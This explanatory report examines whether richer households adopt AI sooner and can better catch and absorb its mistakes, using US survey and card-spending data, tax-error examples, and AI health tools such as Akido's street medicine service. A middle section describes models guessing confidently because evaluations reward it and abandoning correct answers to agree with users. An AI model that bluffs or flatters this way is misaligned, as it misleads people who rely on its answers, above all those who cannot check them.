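# Do the wealthy adopt AI first? Income, the cost of AI mistakes and the economic gap

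## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument that AI favours the wealthy has two parts. People with more money adopt AI tools sooner and use better versions, and they can also more easily notice, fix and withstand the mistakes those tools make. If both are true, the same technology is worth more to a rich household than to a poor one and could widen the economic gap between them. The argument builds on older research into the "digital divide", which distinguished formal access to a technology from effective use of it, as Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues recall in *Agentic Inequality* (2026).

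Suppose someone in each of two households worked a lot of overtime during the year and asks a chatbot whether the extra pay is taxable. The chatbot says clearly, but wrongly, that it is not. The richer household has an accountant, who includes the overtime in the return before filing it. If the accountant had missed the error, the household would have paid the resulting bill from savings. The poorer household has no accountant and no savings. It files the return as the chatbot advised, spends the refund on rent, and months later gets a bill for the tax, a penalty and interest.

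The households are imaginary, but the error is plausible. Julie Siegel, a former US Treasury official, pointed out in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has a form headed "No tax on overtime", which may lead a chatbot to conclude wrongly that all overtime pay is tax-free. In Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, a specialist in tax disputes describes a client who got into trouble after a chatbot said there was no need to report crypto income under $3,000. The OECD's *Romanian Taxpayers Penalized After Relying on AI Chatbot for Tax Advice* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's database of AI incidents, lists two people who owed penalties and interest after following wrong advice, though its summary is AI-generated and gives few details.

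US penalty rules tend to favour households with accountants. According to *Penalty Relief Due to Reasonable Cause*, when the IRS decides whether to waive a penalty for an inaccurate return, it considers whether the taxpayer sought help from a tax advisor and whether that advisor was competent. It also considers the taxpayer's education and knowledge of tax law, which may help poorer households somewhat. Lack of money does not by itself excuse late payment, and interest accrues until the taxpayer has paid in full.

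### Five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Richer people adopt AI sooner than poorer people, or use better versions of it.
2. AI tools make mistakes that matter to the people who rely on them.
3. Noticing a mistake, repairing it and absorbing what remains of the loss takes money, time and knowledge.
4. Richer people have more of these resources, or can buy them.
5. The same tool therefore has a higher net value for a rich person than for a poor one, and the difference accumulates.

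The opening premise joins two claims that need separate evidence. *Adoption* means regular use of a technology by a person, household or firm, so someone who tried a chatbot once has not adopted it. An *adoption lag*, the time by which one group's use trails another's, can close. *Model tier* is the version of an AI service a person gets, from free and limited to paid and strongest, and differences in tier can persist after everybody has adopted. Both depend on *access*, which means being able to use a tool at all, given its price, the device and connection it needs, and the skill it takes. Sharp and colleagues expect basic systems to spread widely while the most valuable uses stay unequal. They also allow that, where the gains from stronger models taper off, a cheaper tier may be good enough for most everyday tasks.

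AI tools still make mistakes that matter, even though the models have improved quickly. Tax returns are a useful test because each has a right answer. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested current models on returns that certified accountants had written. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38 percent of them exactly right working from the tax instructions alone, and 66 percent when it could also search the web. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, got 6 percent right without search. These gaps suggest that the tier a person uses affects how many mistakes there are to catch.

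How a person uses the model also affects this. GPT-6 got every return right when it wrote a tax program, ran it and revised it based on the results. Few households would think of asking for that, and fewer could tell whether the model had done it properly. So the same model that makes the error can avoid it, but an ordinary user who types an ordinary question does not get that benefit.

*Error correction*, as the third premise uses the term, means noticing a mistake, repairing it and absorbing any remaining loss. Noticing a mistake depends mostly on knowledge, either the household's own or a professional's. Repairing it takes time and sometimes fees. Absorbing the remaining loss takes a *buffer*, meaning savings, credit, insurance or family help that lets a household take a loss without cutting essentials. A household may be good at one of these and bad at another. A retired bookkeeper with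 little money might spot the overtime error at once, while a well-paid surgeon might miss it but easily afford the penalty.

Some evidence suggests that people differ in their ability to catch AI mistakes. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that less expert users are more passive and more accepting of what AI produces. Expert users experience higher failure rates, which the paper links to the harder problems they take on. Counting failures would therefore make experts look worse off, even though they get more out of the tool. This evidence concerns skill, not money, and how closely this kind of skill follows income is a separate question.

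Poorer people may also receive worse information to begin with. In *Channels of Tax Law (Mis)Information*, Cauble (2026) found many cases in which the tax information that US companies and other third parties give people is less accurate for taxpayers with lower incomes. One property company's guide for first-time buyers describes mortgage interest as a tax break that many of them qualify for, but only 18 percent of US homeowners claimed it in 2018. Cauble studied company websites and letters, but a chatbot that draws on such pages could easily repeat the same bias.

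A tool's net value to a household is what the household gains from right answers, minus what it spends on checking answers and what it loses from the mistakes that get through. Better checking reduces the number of mistakes that get through, and a buffer reduces the harm each one does. A rich household may well have more money at stake because its affairs are more complicated, so the comparison has to be based on harm to the household and not on dollars alone. If AI tools stopped making serious mistakes, this part of the argument would no longer apply, and only the differences in timing and tier would remain.

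The claim that advantages accumulate needs separate evidence. A household that comes out ahead has more to spend on the next tool and more to fall back on if that one fails, but small advantages can also fade as a technology becomes cheap. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), offers a way to tell which to expect by separating prediction, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, from judgment, which assigns values to consequences. AI narrows the gap between people who differ mainly in prediction and widens it between people who differ in judgment. In a study of call-centre staff that the paper cites for prediction, novices and low-skilled workers improved by 34 percent while the most skilled hardly changed. In a debating competition, where judgment mattered more, access to AI made the stronger debaters 12 percent more likely to win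 and did little for the weaker ones. Deciding whether an answer is safe to act on looks more like judgment, which favours the view that advantages accumulate, though neither study measured what happened to rich and poor households.

### Why the mistakes are hard to see

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns the patterns in a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this training leads to plausible falsehoods even when the text contains no errors. Many facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected, before any further refinement, to make up at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

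Later training reduces such errors but still encourages guessing. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally good model that says when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues compare this with students who bluff in exams. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people whose ratings guide the training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. False answers therefore tend to sound as confident as true ones, so readers can't spot them by their style.

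*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) finds that subtle errors, such as flawed reasoning, go unnoticed without expertise in the subject. A search engine shows several sources that may disagree, whereas a chatbot gives one answer. Challenging that answer is an unreliable check, because a model may abandon a correct statement to agree with the user. In the tax tests, GPT-6 with web search filled in almost 89 percent of the individual cells correctly but still got a third of the returns wrong, so someone who checked a few lines at random would probably have found no mistakes.

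More is at stake when people use an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out a task of several steps for them, such as buying, filing or negotiating. A person who asks a question can check the answer before acting on it, or show it to somebody who might notice a mistake. An agent with permission to file a tax return may remove that chance. A mistake at an early step can also affect later ones, leaving the person to work out what went wrong after the transaction is finished. Sharp and colleagues add that agents may deal directly with other people's agents, bidding or bargaining faster than any human can follow. A weak agent can then lose its owner money without making a recognisable error.

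### The rival claim

The opposing claim is that poorer people come to depend on AI before the rich do, because they cannot afford the human alternative. This claim relies on *substitution*, which means using AI in place of a human professional rather than alongside one. In *Tax Advice and AI*, Soled and Galler describe how US taxpayers previously had to choose between costly professional advice and their own research. AI now offers something like professional advice at little or no cost, and people who could never afford a professional have the most reason to use it.

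The IRS eliminated Direct File, a free filing tool that had saved each taxpayer who used it $160. Siegel told CBS News that people are turning to chatbots because the government withdrew an application it had already built. The same report cites an Adobe poll in which about 26 percent of people used AI for their returns this year, up from 11 percent the year before. The poll does not show how many of them would have used the free tool, so Siegel's explanation is only a reasonable guess.

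The two claims can both be true because they concern different uses. A consultant may pay for a strong model at work long before a cleaner uses AI regularly for anything. But the cleaner may be the first to ask a free chatbot what to do about an eviction notice, because the consultant would send one to a lawyer. A survey that measures only whether people use AI would put the consultant ahead and miss the cleaner's use of it for advice that could affect whether they keep their home.

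The rival claim is consistent with the premises about mistakes, and in one respect strengthens them. Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer alternatives to rely more heavily on agents, which leaves them more exposed to faults and interruptions in the service. Someone who uses AI because they have no lawyer, for example, also lacks a lawyer to check its answers. The conclusion about net value is less certain. The chatbot improves slightly on the good advice the consultant already had, but the cleaner may otherwise have no advice at all. A tool that is usually right could be worth a great deal to the cleaner, even after accounting for its mistakes. That depends on how often it is wrong and how bad the consequences are, which will differ between a question about a form and one about chest pain.

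### Income, wealth and decisions about people

"Rich" can refer to income or to wealth. Income is what a household receives over a period from work, investments or benefits. Wealth is what it owns at one time, less its debts. In 2024 the highest-earning fifth of US households received 52 percent of all income and the lowest fifth 3 percent, according to a speech on AI and inequality collected by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Those figures do not show who could pay an unexpected tax bill. A young doctor with large student debts has a high income but small reserves, while a pensioner who owns a house outright may have a low income but large reserves.

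People pay for a monthly subscription to a better model tier mostly out of income, while their ability to survive a mistake depends more on wealth. A survey that records only income can therefore test the claim about adoption much better than the claim about error correction. AI may also move income inequality and wealth inequality in opposite directions. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, concludes that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing some high-income workers while increasing wealth inequality, because those same workers are better placed to benefit from higher returns on capital.

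So far the person has chosen the tool, but often an institution chooses it and applies it to the person. An *automated decision* is a decision about someone, such as whether to grant a benefit or loan or pay a claim, that software makes wholly or largely by itself. The claim about adoption does not directly apply here, because the benefits office or bank adopts the software and the applicant cannot pay for a better tier of it. The claims about mistakes still apply. Correcting an error now includes *contesting* the decision, which means asking the institution to explain, review or reverse it. An applicant who lives on the benefit may have to do this while the payments are stopped.

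## Who uses AI, by household income

US surveys and card data largely support the first premise, that richer people adopt AI sooner or use better versions of it. The highest-income households are about twice as likely as the lowest-income households to have used AI, and between two and five times as likely to pay for it. This ratio varies by product, from about six for Claude to about one half for Meta AI. Frequent use is the measure closest to adoption as defined above, but the evidence on how it varies with income is the weakest.

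### Any use

The US Census Bureau asked about AI use in its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey from 16 to 25 June 2025 and published the results in April 2026. *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) reports a sample of about 30,000 households and describes the survey as experimental. According to the Atlanta Regional Commission, a planning agency that analysed the responses, 7,485 people responded. The question was whether "you or anyone in your household" had used an AI tool in the last two months for any of eight purposes, such as finding facts or helping with schoolwork. Translation tools, virtual assistants and AI built into search engines all counted.

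That standard is easy to meet, and 57 percent of adults met it. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports 40.2 percent for households with incomes under $25,000 and 76.7 percent for those with $150,000 or more. For the lowest bracket, Bailey (2026), in *Who Benefits From AI?*, gives 42 percent, while Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, calculated 39.2 percent from the individual responses. Small choices, such as whether to drop people who skipped the question, can move a figure by a point or so, and sampling error for a bracket of this size is probably at least two or three points either way. About 40 percent is the best-supported figure, but under any of these estimates the top bracket is nearly twice as likely to report use.

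Because the question covers everyone in the household, a household counts as a user even if only one teenager uses a chatbot for homework. Households with more earners tend to have higher incomes and more people who might have tried AI, so the answers may exaggerate the difference in AI use between rich and poor individuals.

For *Americans and AI 2026*, the Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 whether they themselves ever use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Among lower-income adults 41 percent did, compared with 49 percent of middle-income and 66 percent of upper-income adults. Pew adjusts incomes for household size and local prices. For a household of three, "lower" means under about $51,900 and "upper" means over about $155,600. Upper-income adults were about 1.6 times as likely as lower-income adults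 to use a chatbot. This is a smaller difference than in the Census data, though Pew's lower tier reaches much further up the income scale.

Some of the difference comes from awareness rather than price. One in five lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4 percent of upper-income adults. Among non-users of all incomes, six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and fewer than a third said the same about not knowing how. Pew did not include cost among the five reasons it offered them, so the survey does not measure how many people stay away because of it.

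### Frequent use

Many workers who have used AI do not use it often. In a March 2026 Census Bureau survey, 55 percent of workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work. The bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 30 percent of those users had not used it in the previous week and only 24 percent had used it every day. About 13 percent of all workers therefore used AI daily.

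The Bureau broke these results down by education, which is only a rough guide to income. Among workers with a bachelor's degree, 46 percent had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16 percent of those with a high school diploma or less. The difference in recent use was much smaller among people who already used AI at work, with 75 percent of graduates having used it in the last week, compared with 59 percent of the least educated group. Education seems to matter more for whether workers start using AI than for whether they keep using it.

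For *AI at Work* (2026), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,533 US adults in the workforce from 11 to 16 June 2026. Three in ten used AI at work at least weekly. Half of workers who earned under $50,000 and had no college degree never used it at work, whereas 80 percent of graduates used it at least occasionally. This comparison mixes pay with education, so it is weak evidence about pay alone. Four in ten workers earning over $100,000 thought AI would improve their job, while more than one in five of those earning under $50,000 thought it would make theirs worse.

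The Financial Times and the research company Focaldata polled 4,000 US and UK workers in February and March 2026, in the first wave of their survey. The Financial Times' *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens* reports that more than 60 percent of the best-paid workers used AI daily, compared with 16 percent of lower earners. Focaldata also reports that fewer than one in five workers overall used AI daily. These figures are consistent only if the best-paid group is small. If everyone else used AI daily at the 16 percent rate, that group could make up at most about 9 percent of workers. The poll therefore suggests that a small group at the top is far more likely to use AI daily, but it is weaker evidence that use rises steadily with income.

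Richer users are also more likely to say AI helps them. Bailey reports that in the June 2025 Census survey, 53 percent of users in the top bracket said AI made them more productive, compared with 30 percent of users in households under $25,000. Multiplying these percentages by the share of households that use AI gives an estimate that includes non-users. By that estimate, AI made about 41 percent of everyone in the top bracket feel more productive and 12 percent in the bottom one, a ratio of more than three to one. The estimate is rough because some respondents lived in households where someone else was the user.

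Bailey describes an Anthropic survey of 81,000 users of its Claude AI that complicates this pattern, because the lowest- and highest-paid workers reported the largest productivity gains. Low-wage workers often said that AI let them take on tasks they couldn't do before. These gains are self-reported and may differ from measured productivity. Few people on low incomes use Claude, and those who do may be unusually skilled or motivated. The survey therefore suggests that poorer people can gain a lot from AI, but it can't show how much a typical low-wage worker would gain.

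### Paying for AI

Card data record what people spent, so they do not depend on memory. But they miss free use and anything an employer pays for, and each bank's data cover only its own customers.

CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* lists the standard paid version of ChatGPT at $20 a month and the most expensive one at $100. The standard plan costs $240 a year, which is about 1 percent of a $25,000 income and 0.16 percent of a $150,000 income. The $100 plan would take almost 5 percent of a $25,000 income.

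About 3 percent of Bank of America's customer households paid for AI services in early 2026, and the median payment was $20 a month, according to the Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). The share was highest among households earning over $125,000. Spending per paying household grew fastest among those earning $75,000 to $125,000, more than twice as fast as among those earning over $125,000.

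PNC, another large US bank, divides its customers into thirds by estimated household income. Its *Consumer Health Check* (2026) reports that 0.6 percent of the lowest third had a generative AI subscription in January 2026, compared with 1.3 percent of the middle third and 3.0 percent of the highest. Consumer Edge, which analyses card spending across banks, found smaller relative differences between income groups in the first quarter of 2026. About 5 percent of cardholders with incomes of $150,000 or more paid for at least one AI service, compared with between 2.4 and 3.7 percent in every lower income group.

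The richest group was about five times as likely as the poorest to pay for AI in PNC's data, and about twice as likely in Consumer Edge's. The two companies group incomes differently and may not count the same services. Consumer Edge, for instance, includes tools for making music and images. PNC also estimates income from deposits, so a well-paid customer whose salary goes to another bank could be counted as low-income. The richest group was more likely to pay in both datasets, but neither ratio is precise enough to use alone.

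Few households at any income level pay for AI, and even in PNC's highest-income third, 97 percent had no subscription. By comparison, a PNC economist told CBS News that about a quarter of US consumers pay for streaming. For most rich households, any advantage in model tier must therefore come from something other than a personal subscription, most likely an employer. A consultant who uses a company licence all day appears as a non-payer in card data, and jobs that come with such a licence are probably better paid than average. The card data may therefore understate how unequal access to the better tiers is.

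### Which product people use

Epoch AI, a research group, worked with Ipsos to ask US adults which AI services they had used in the past week. It pooled three surveys from March and April 2026, with 5,069 respondents in total. The survey listed an invented service, "Clarity AI", to catch careless answers, and Epoch removed people who said they used it.

Epoch published the income mix of each service's users. Of the people who used ChatGPT weekly, 60.3 percent lived in households with incomes of $100,000 or more and 17.2 percent in households under $50,000. Those figures mean little without the mix in the whole population, because half of US adults live in $100,000-plus households and 24 percent in households under $50,000. Dividing each share of users by the matching share of the population shows whether a group is over- or under-represented:

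- $100,000 or more: 60.3 ÷ 50 = 1.21
- under $50,000: 17.2 ÷ 24 = 0.72

Dividing the first result by the second gives 1.7, so an adult in the richer group was about 1.7 times as likely to use ChatGPT in a given week. The total number of ChatGPT users cancels out, so this ratio can be compared between large and small services.

| Service | Weekly users in survey | Share from $100,000+ households | Share from households under $50,000 | Likelihood of use, richer relative to poorer |
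|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 201 | 79.8% | 6.4% | 6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 590 | 63.7% | 14.6% | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT | 1,611 | 60.3% | 17.2% | 1.7 |
| Google Gemini | 1,105 | 55.9% | 19.6% | 1.4 |
| Grok | 221 | 56.2% | 21.6% | 1.2 |
| Meta AI | 359 | 36.5% | 32.1% | 0.55 |

The Claude figure is imprecise because only 201 respondents used it. The 6.4 percent represents about 13 people, so a few different answers would change the result a lot. Using the ends of Epoch's 90 percent confidence intervals instead of its central estimates gives ratios from about 3.5 to 16. Even the lowest ratio is twice ChatGPT's, so Claude's users are almost certainly richer than ChatGPT's, but "six times" is only a rough estimate. Claude also has far fewer users, at about 4 percent of respondents compared with 32 percent for ChatGPT.

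The population shares come from a different source, the Census Bureau's 2024 income data, and Epoch could only approximate the adult population from them. An error in that approximation would change every number in the last column by the same proportion, so the order of the services would stay the same.

Price cannot explain much of the difference between Claude and ChatGPT, since both have a free version and a standard plan at $17 to $20 a month. How people come across each product probably matters more. Meta puts its assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where people find it without looking for it. Microsoft sells Copilot to employers along with its office software, and Claude is popular with programmers and other professionals. The services people use therefore differ by income even when they are free, but those used by richer people are not necessarily better.

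### Income, education, age and occupation

Richer people are also better educated on average and more likely to work at a computer. Ford and Ford tried to separate these influences with a regression on the June 2025 Census responses. The regression estimates how much AI use differs by income among people who are alike in education, age, sex, race, telework and whether they live in a metropolitan area.

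Before any adjustment, households in the top bracket were 37 percentage points more likely to use AI than those in the bottom one. Adjusting for other characteristics reduced the difference to 21 points, so those characteristics account for a little under half of the income gap. Education and age had strong effects of their own. People with graduate degrees were 26 points more likely to report using AI than those who had not gone to college, and people over 70 were 33 points less likely than those under 30.

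Ford and Ford conclude that the main obstacle is "human capital", meaning skills and education, rather than access. Their best evidence is that households with incomes of $25,000 to $50,000 were no more likely to use AI, within the margin of error, than households with less than $25,000. If money were the obstacle, a rise in income should matter most to the poorest households. But use rises by about 15 points once income passes $50,000, which could also mean that people below that level lack a good device or a reliable connection. An adjusted difference of 21 points is also too large to dismiss.

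Part of the remaining gap may come from things the regression did not measure well. It used the education and age of the person who answered, but the question covered the whole household. A retired parent with little schooling may have answered for a home where a graduate daughter uses AI every day. The regression's only measure of occupation was whether people teleworked.

Occupation probably explains a good deal of the difference in AI use between income groups. In the Groundwork survey, 54 percent of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21 percent of blue-collar workers. A survey of 100,000 Danish workers that Ford and Ford summarise found that the main barriers for non-users were employers' restrictions and the need for training, neither of which has much to do with a household's budget. The Financial Times' *Will AI widen inequality between workers?* also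 uses occupation to reconcile its poll with experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most. The experiments compare people within one occupation who all have the tool, while the poll covers the whole economy, where some occupations use AI much more than others.

The effect of age on the income gap is harder to predict because it works in both directions. Students and young workers often have low incomes and use AI heavily, which makes the gap look smaller. Retired people also tend to have lower incomes than people in mid-career, but they use AI much less, which makes the gap look larger.

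Among households that use AI, income makes little difference to the number of purposes they use it for. Ford and Ford counted how many of seven purposes each household used AI for, and users averaged 2.4. Only the top income bracket stood out, at about 15 percent higher. About a third of non-users had actively opted out of AI, but that share showed no clear pattern by income, so deliberate refusal does not explain the income gap in AI use. The kinds of purposes may differ more than the number. Ford and Ford cite a survey of 1,000 US and UK adults in which people of higher socioeconomic status used chatbots more for writing, coding and data analysis, while those of lower status asked more about entertainment and general knowledge.

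The first premise requires only that richer people use AI more, so the unadjusted gap is the right test, and it supports the premise. The adjusted gap is more useful for estimating what would change if poorer households simply had more money. Their use would probably rise, but by much less than the raw figures suggest.

### Whether the gap is growing

Card data provide the clearest evidence on change over time. The gap between rich and poor, in percentage points, more than doubled in one dataset and nearly doubled in the other. The ratio of their rates stayed about the same or fell slightly.

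| Data and date | Lowest income group paying | Highest income group paying | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNC, January 2025 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.0 | 6 |
| PNC, January 2026 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 2.4 | 5 |
| Consumer Edge, early 2025 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Consumer Edge, early 2026 | 2.4% | 5.0% | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The Consumer Edge figures for early 2025 are derived from the growth and gaps it published. The apparent fall in PNC's ratio may be mostly rounding, because 0.2 percent could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. PNC's growth rates are more reliable, and they were similar for all three income groups, between 153 and 180 percent. When every group grows at about the same rate, the gap in percentage points widens while the ratio hardly changes. Reports that the divide is widening and reports that poorer households are keeping pace could therefore both be accurate.

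The same figures show roughly how far lower-income households lag in adoption. PNC's middle third reached 1.3 percent in January 2026, about where the highest third had been a year earlier. The lowest third, at 0.6 percent, was about where the middle third had been a year earlier. That puts the lowest third roughly two years behind the highest. In Consumer Edge's data, the lowest income group is only about one year behind the highest. These lags describe the first few percent of households to subscribe, and later subscribers may behave differently.

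Most surveys of general AI use cover only one date or have changed their questions. RAND, a US research organisation, surveyed about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers aged 12 to 18, and tracked their use of AI between 2025 and 2026. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) reports that use rose quickly, but that higher-income parents used AI more than lower-income parents and encouraged their children to use it more. RAND describes the divide as widening and thinks that parents' habits are contributing to an income gap in teenagers' use of AI for schoolwork. If so, part of the difference passes from parents to children whether or not the family pays for anything. However, a survey like this cannot easily separate the effect of what parents say from the effect of what schools do, and using AI more for homework does not necessarily mean learning more.

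### Rich and poor countries

The differences between countries appear to be larger than those within the United States, but the figures comparing countries are older. Low-income countries have roughly 9 percent of the world's people. They accounted for less than 1 percent of worldwide traffic to ChatGPT, according to a 2026 study by Liu and Wang in *World Development*, which Ford and Ford cite. The study covered visits to the 40 most popular generative AI tools across more than 200 economies in early 2024, so the share may well have risen since. Counts of website visits can also miss people who reach a chatbot through a phone app or a messaging service, which could matter most in countries where few people own a computer.

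## When AI stands in for a professional people cannot afford

The income gap in AI use nearly disappears when Americans ask about their health. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29 percent used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years earlier. The share was about three in ten across income groups. Pew found that 41 percent of lower-income and 66 percent of upper-income adults used chatbots for any purpose. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 70 percent of lower-income chatbot users ask about health in a typical month, compared with fewer than half of upper-income users. This estimate is rough because the surveys define AI use and income differently, but it fits the rival claim that poorer people turn to AI soonest where they cannot afford a professional.

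### The best available alternative

The rival claim depends on how much a tool improves on the best alternative a person can afford. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good doctor gives the right advice about a rash 90 times out of 100, a chatbot 75 times, and a person guessing alone 50 times. Someone with no doctor gains 25 right answers per 100 questions by using the chatbot, while someone with a good doctor would lose 15 by switching, so they would sensibly decline. The same reasoning applies to people who represent themselves in court with a chatbot's help because they can't pay a lawyer.

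Richer patients can use both AI and a professional, and gain a little. So AI could narrow the gap in care between rich and poor patients but still leave the poor with worse care.

A count of right answers doesn't measure how much harm each wrong one does. The 75 in the example may also come from a test in which an expert typed the question, whereas a worried person at home might leave out an important symptom. And if a chatbot persuades someone to cancel an appointment they could have kept, its advice should be compared, rather than with no advice, with what they would have been told at the appointment.

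### Who asks AI about health, and why

In an earlier KFF poll of 1,343 adults, conducted from 24 February to 2 March 2026, 29 percent had asked AI about their physical health in the previous year, with no difference between insured and uninsured adults. But uninsured adults were about twice as likely to have asked AI for mental health advice, at 30 percent compared with 14 percent of insured adults.

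Age explains part of that difference. Adults under 30 were more than three times as likely as those over 50 to ask AI about their mental health, and they are also more likely to be uninsured. Another part may arise because US emergency rooms have to treat urgent physical problems whether or not the patient can pay, while no similar rule covers weekly therapy.

KFF also asked people who had used AI for health why they turned to it. Wanting a quick answer was the most common major reason in every group. Nineteen percent of users overall, and 32 percent of those with household incomes under $40,000, said a major reason was that they could not afford a clinician. A quarter of the lower-income group said a major reason was having no regular clinician. The poll included only 458 people who had used AI for health, so the figures for low-income users are imprecise.

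The non-profit West Health and the polling company Gallup found a wider gap in a larger survey, of 5,660 adults, conducted between October and December 2025. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) covers those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days. Among those earning under $24,000, 32 percent had done so because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 percent of those earning $180,000 or more. This is the best evidence that using AI because one cannot afford a doctor is concentrated among the poor, although about two-thirds of the poorest users did not give that reason.

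Many poor people do get medical care, but they cut other things to pay for it. In another survey, of nearly 20,000 adults in mid-2025, West Health found that 55 percent of households earning under $24,000 had made such trade-offs, compared with 11 percent of those earning $240,000 or more. A family with no savings, choosing between a clinic bill and a heating bill, saves money if a chatbot's advice that a visit can wait is correct, but would have been better off not asking if the advice is wrong.

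Many people who ask AI about their health do not see a clinician afterwards. In KFF's poll, 58 percent of those who asked about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42 percent of those who asked about mental health. Many of these questions would never have needed a clinician, so the share who did not follow up overstates how often AI replaces one.

West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports answers to a more precise question, whether people had not seen a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them. Fourteen percent said yes. These people would otherwise have seen a clinician, so they are the most likely to have lost by using the chatbot. Skipping the visit may have been sensible for a cold and dangerous for a lump, and the survey can't distinguish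 the two. The published results also don't divide this group by income.

West Health converts the 14 percent into 14 million Americans, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate that about 66 million adults have ever used AI for health. Fourteen percent of 66 million is about 9 million. The percentage is more reliable than the total.

In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that 11 percent of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. This figure includes only the bad advice people noticed. In KFF's May poll, adults with incomes of $90,000 or more were more likely than others to feel confident that they could tell true health information from false, though confidence is a poor measure of skill.

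### Akido and its critics

Akido, a Los Angeles company known until recently as Akido Labs, has built a medical service around this kind of substitution. Its nearly 100 clinics take both private and public insurance, so not all its patients are poor. But its street medicine teams treat homeless people, and Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for all of that work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*.

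LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?* describes how a street visit works:

1. An outreach worker, who need not have medical training, meets the patient with a tablet that runs Akido's software, ScopeAI.
2. The software suggests questions, records and transcribes the answers, and suggests further questions based on them.
3. When it has enough information, it proposes diagnoses, tests and prescriptions.
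4. A doctor reviews these remotely, usually on the same day, and approves them, changes them or arranges to see the patient.

In a demonstration with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing, the software suggested a diagnosis of chronic bronchitis or a related lung disease, and recommended a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an inhaler. Because the software chose the questions, it had already shaped the case before the doctor reviewed it. If nobody asked about something, the doctor may have no reason to think of it.

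Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician, argued against this model in the Guardian, saying that nobody should use homeless or low-income patients as subjects for an AI rollout. Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at the University of Southern California, told LAist about a patient with scabies who couldn't use the usual treatment, a wash, because he had no access to a shower. Feldman prescribed tablets instead, and then had to decide whether to hand over the second dose a week early and risk somebody stealing it. He doubts that the software, or a doctor who had never seen where the patient lived, could have made that decision. Mistakes also do these patients more harm, because they may have no easy way to reach the doctor again if a medicine causes problems.

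Akido answers that its patients would otherwise wait for care or go without it. Before it introduced the software, each street doctor could look after about 200 homeless patients, and now each can look after closer to 350. Its executives told Fierce Healthcare that eight in ten of these patients have a substance use disorder, and that the programme can start people on medication for opioid addiction within four hours of first contact. Elsewhere, getting an appointment can take days or weeks. Matt Siegler, an Akido executive, argues in Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself 'First AI-Native Health System' in U.S.* that plenty of companies have such technology but few want to use it for homeless people.

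The two sides are partly talking about different patients. The 150 extra people on each doctor's list might otherwise have had no doctor. LAist cites a survey in which only 39 percent of homeless Californians had a primary care provider. The original 200 already had a street doctor, and if the doctor's hours have stayed the same, each of them now gets about 43 percent less time. Akido says its system saves time on routine questions and paperwork. If so, these patients lose little, but Feldman's example suggests that doctors sometimes learn from a routine question that a patient has no shower.

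Akido's published results can't settle this. The company says its software includes the correct diagnosis among its top three suggestions 99 percent of the time, but Feldman's patient had the right diagnosis and still needed a different treatment. Akido told Fierce Healthcare that emergency visits had fallen by 40 percent in some areas, and *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* (Pennic, 2026) reports a 55 percent drop for the Los Angeles encampments. Neither report mentions a comparison group. People often join a health programme when they are unusually ill, so their emergency visits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

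### Trials where doctors are scarce

Better evidence comes from Africa, where many clinics already rely on staff with less training than doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the richer countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care.

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It runs in the background while a clinical officer types up a visit. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice to view, and red means the officer must read a warning before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors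 and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The share of patients who said they did not feel better was not clearly different, at 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group.

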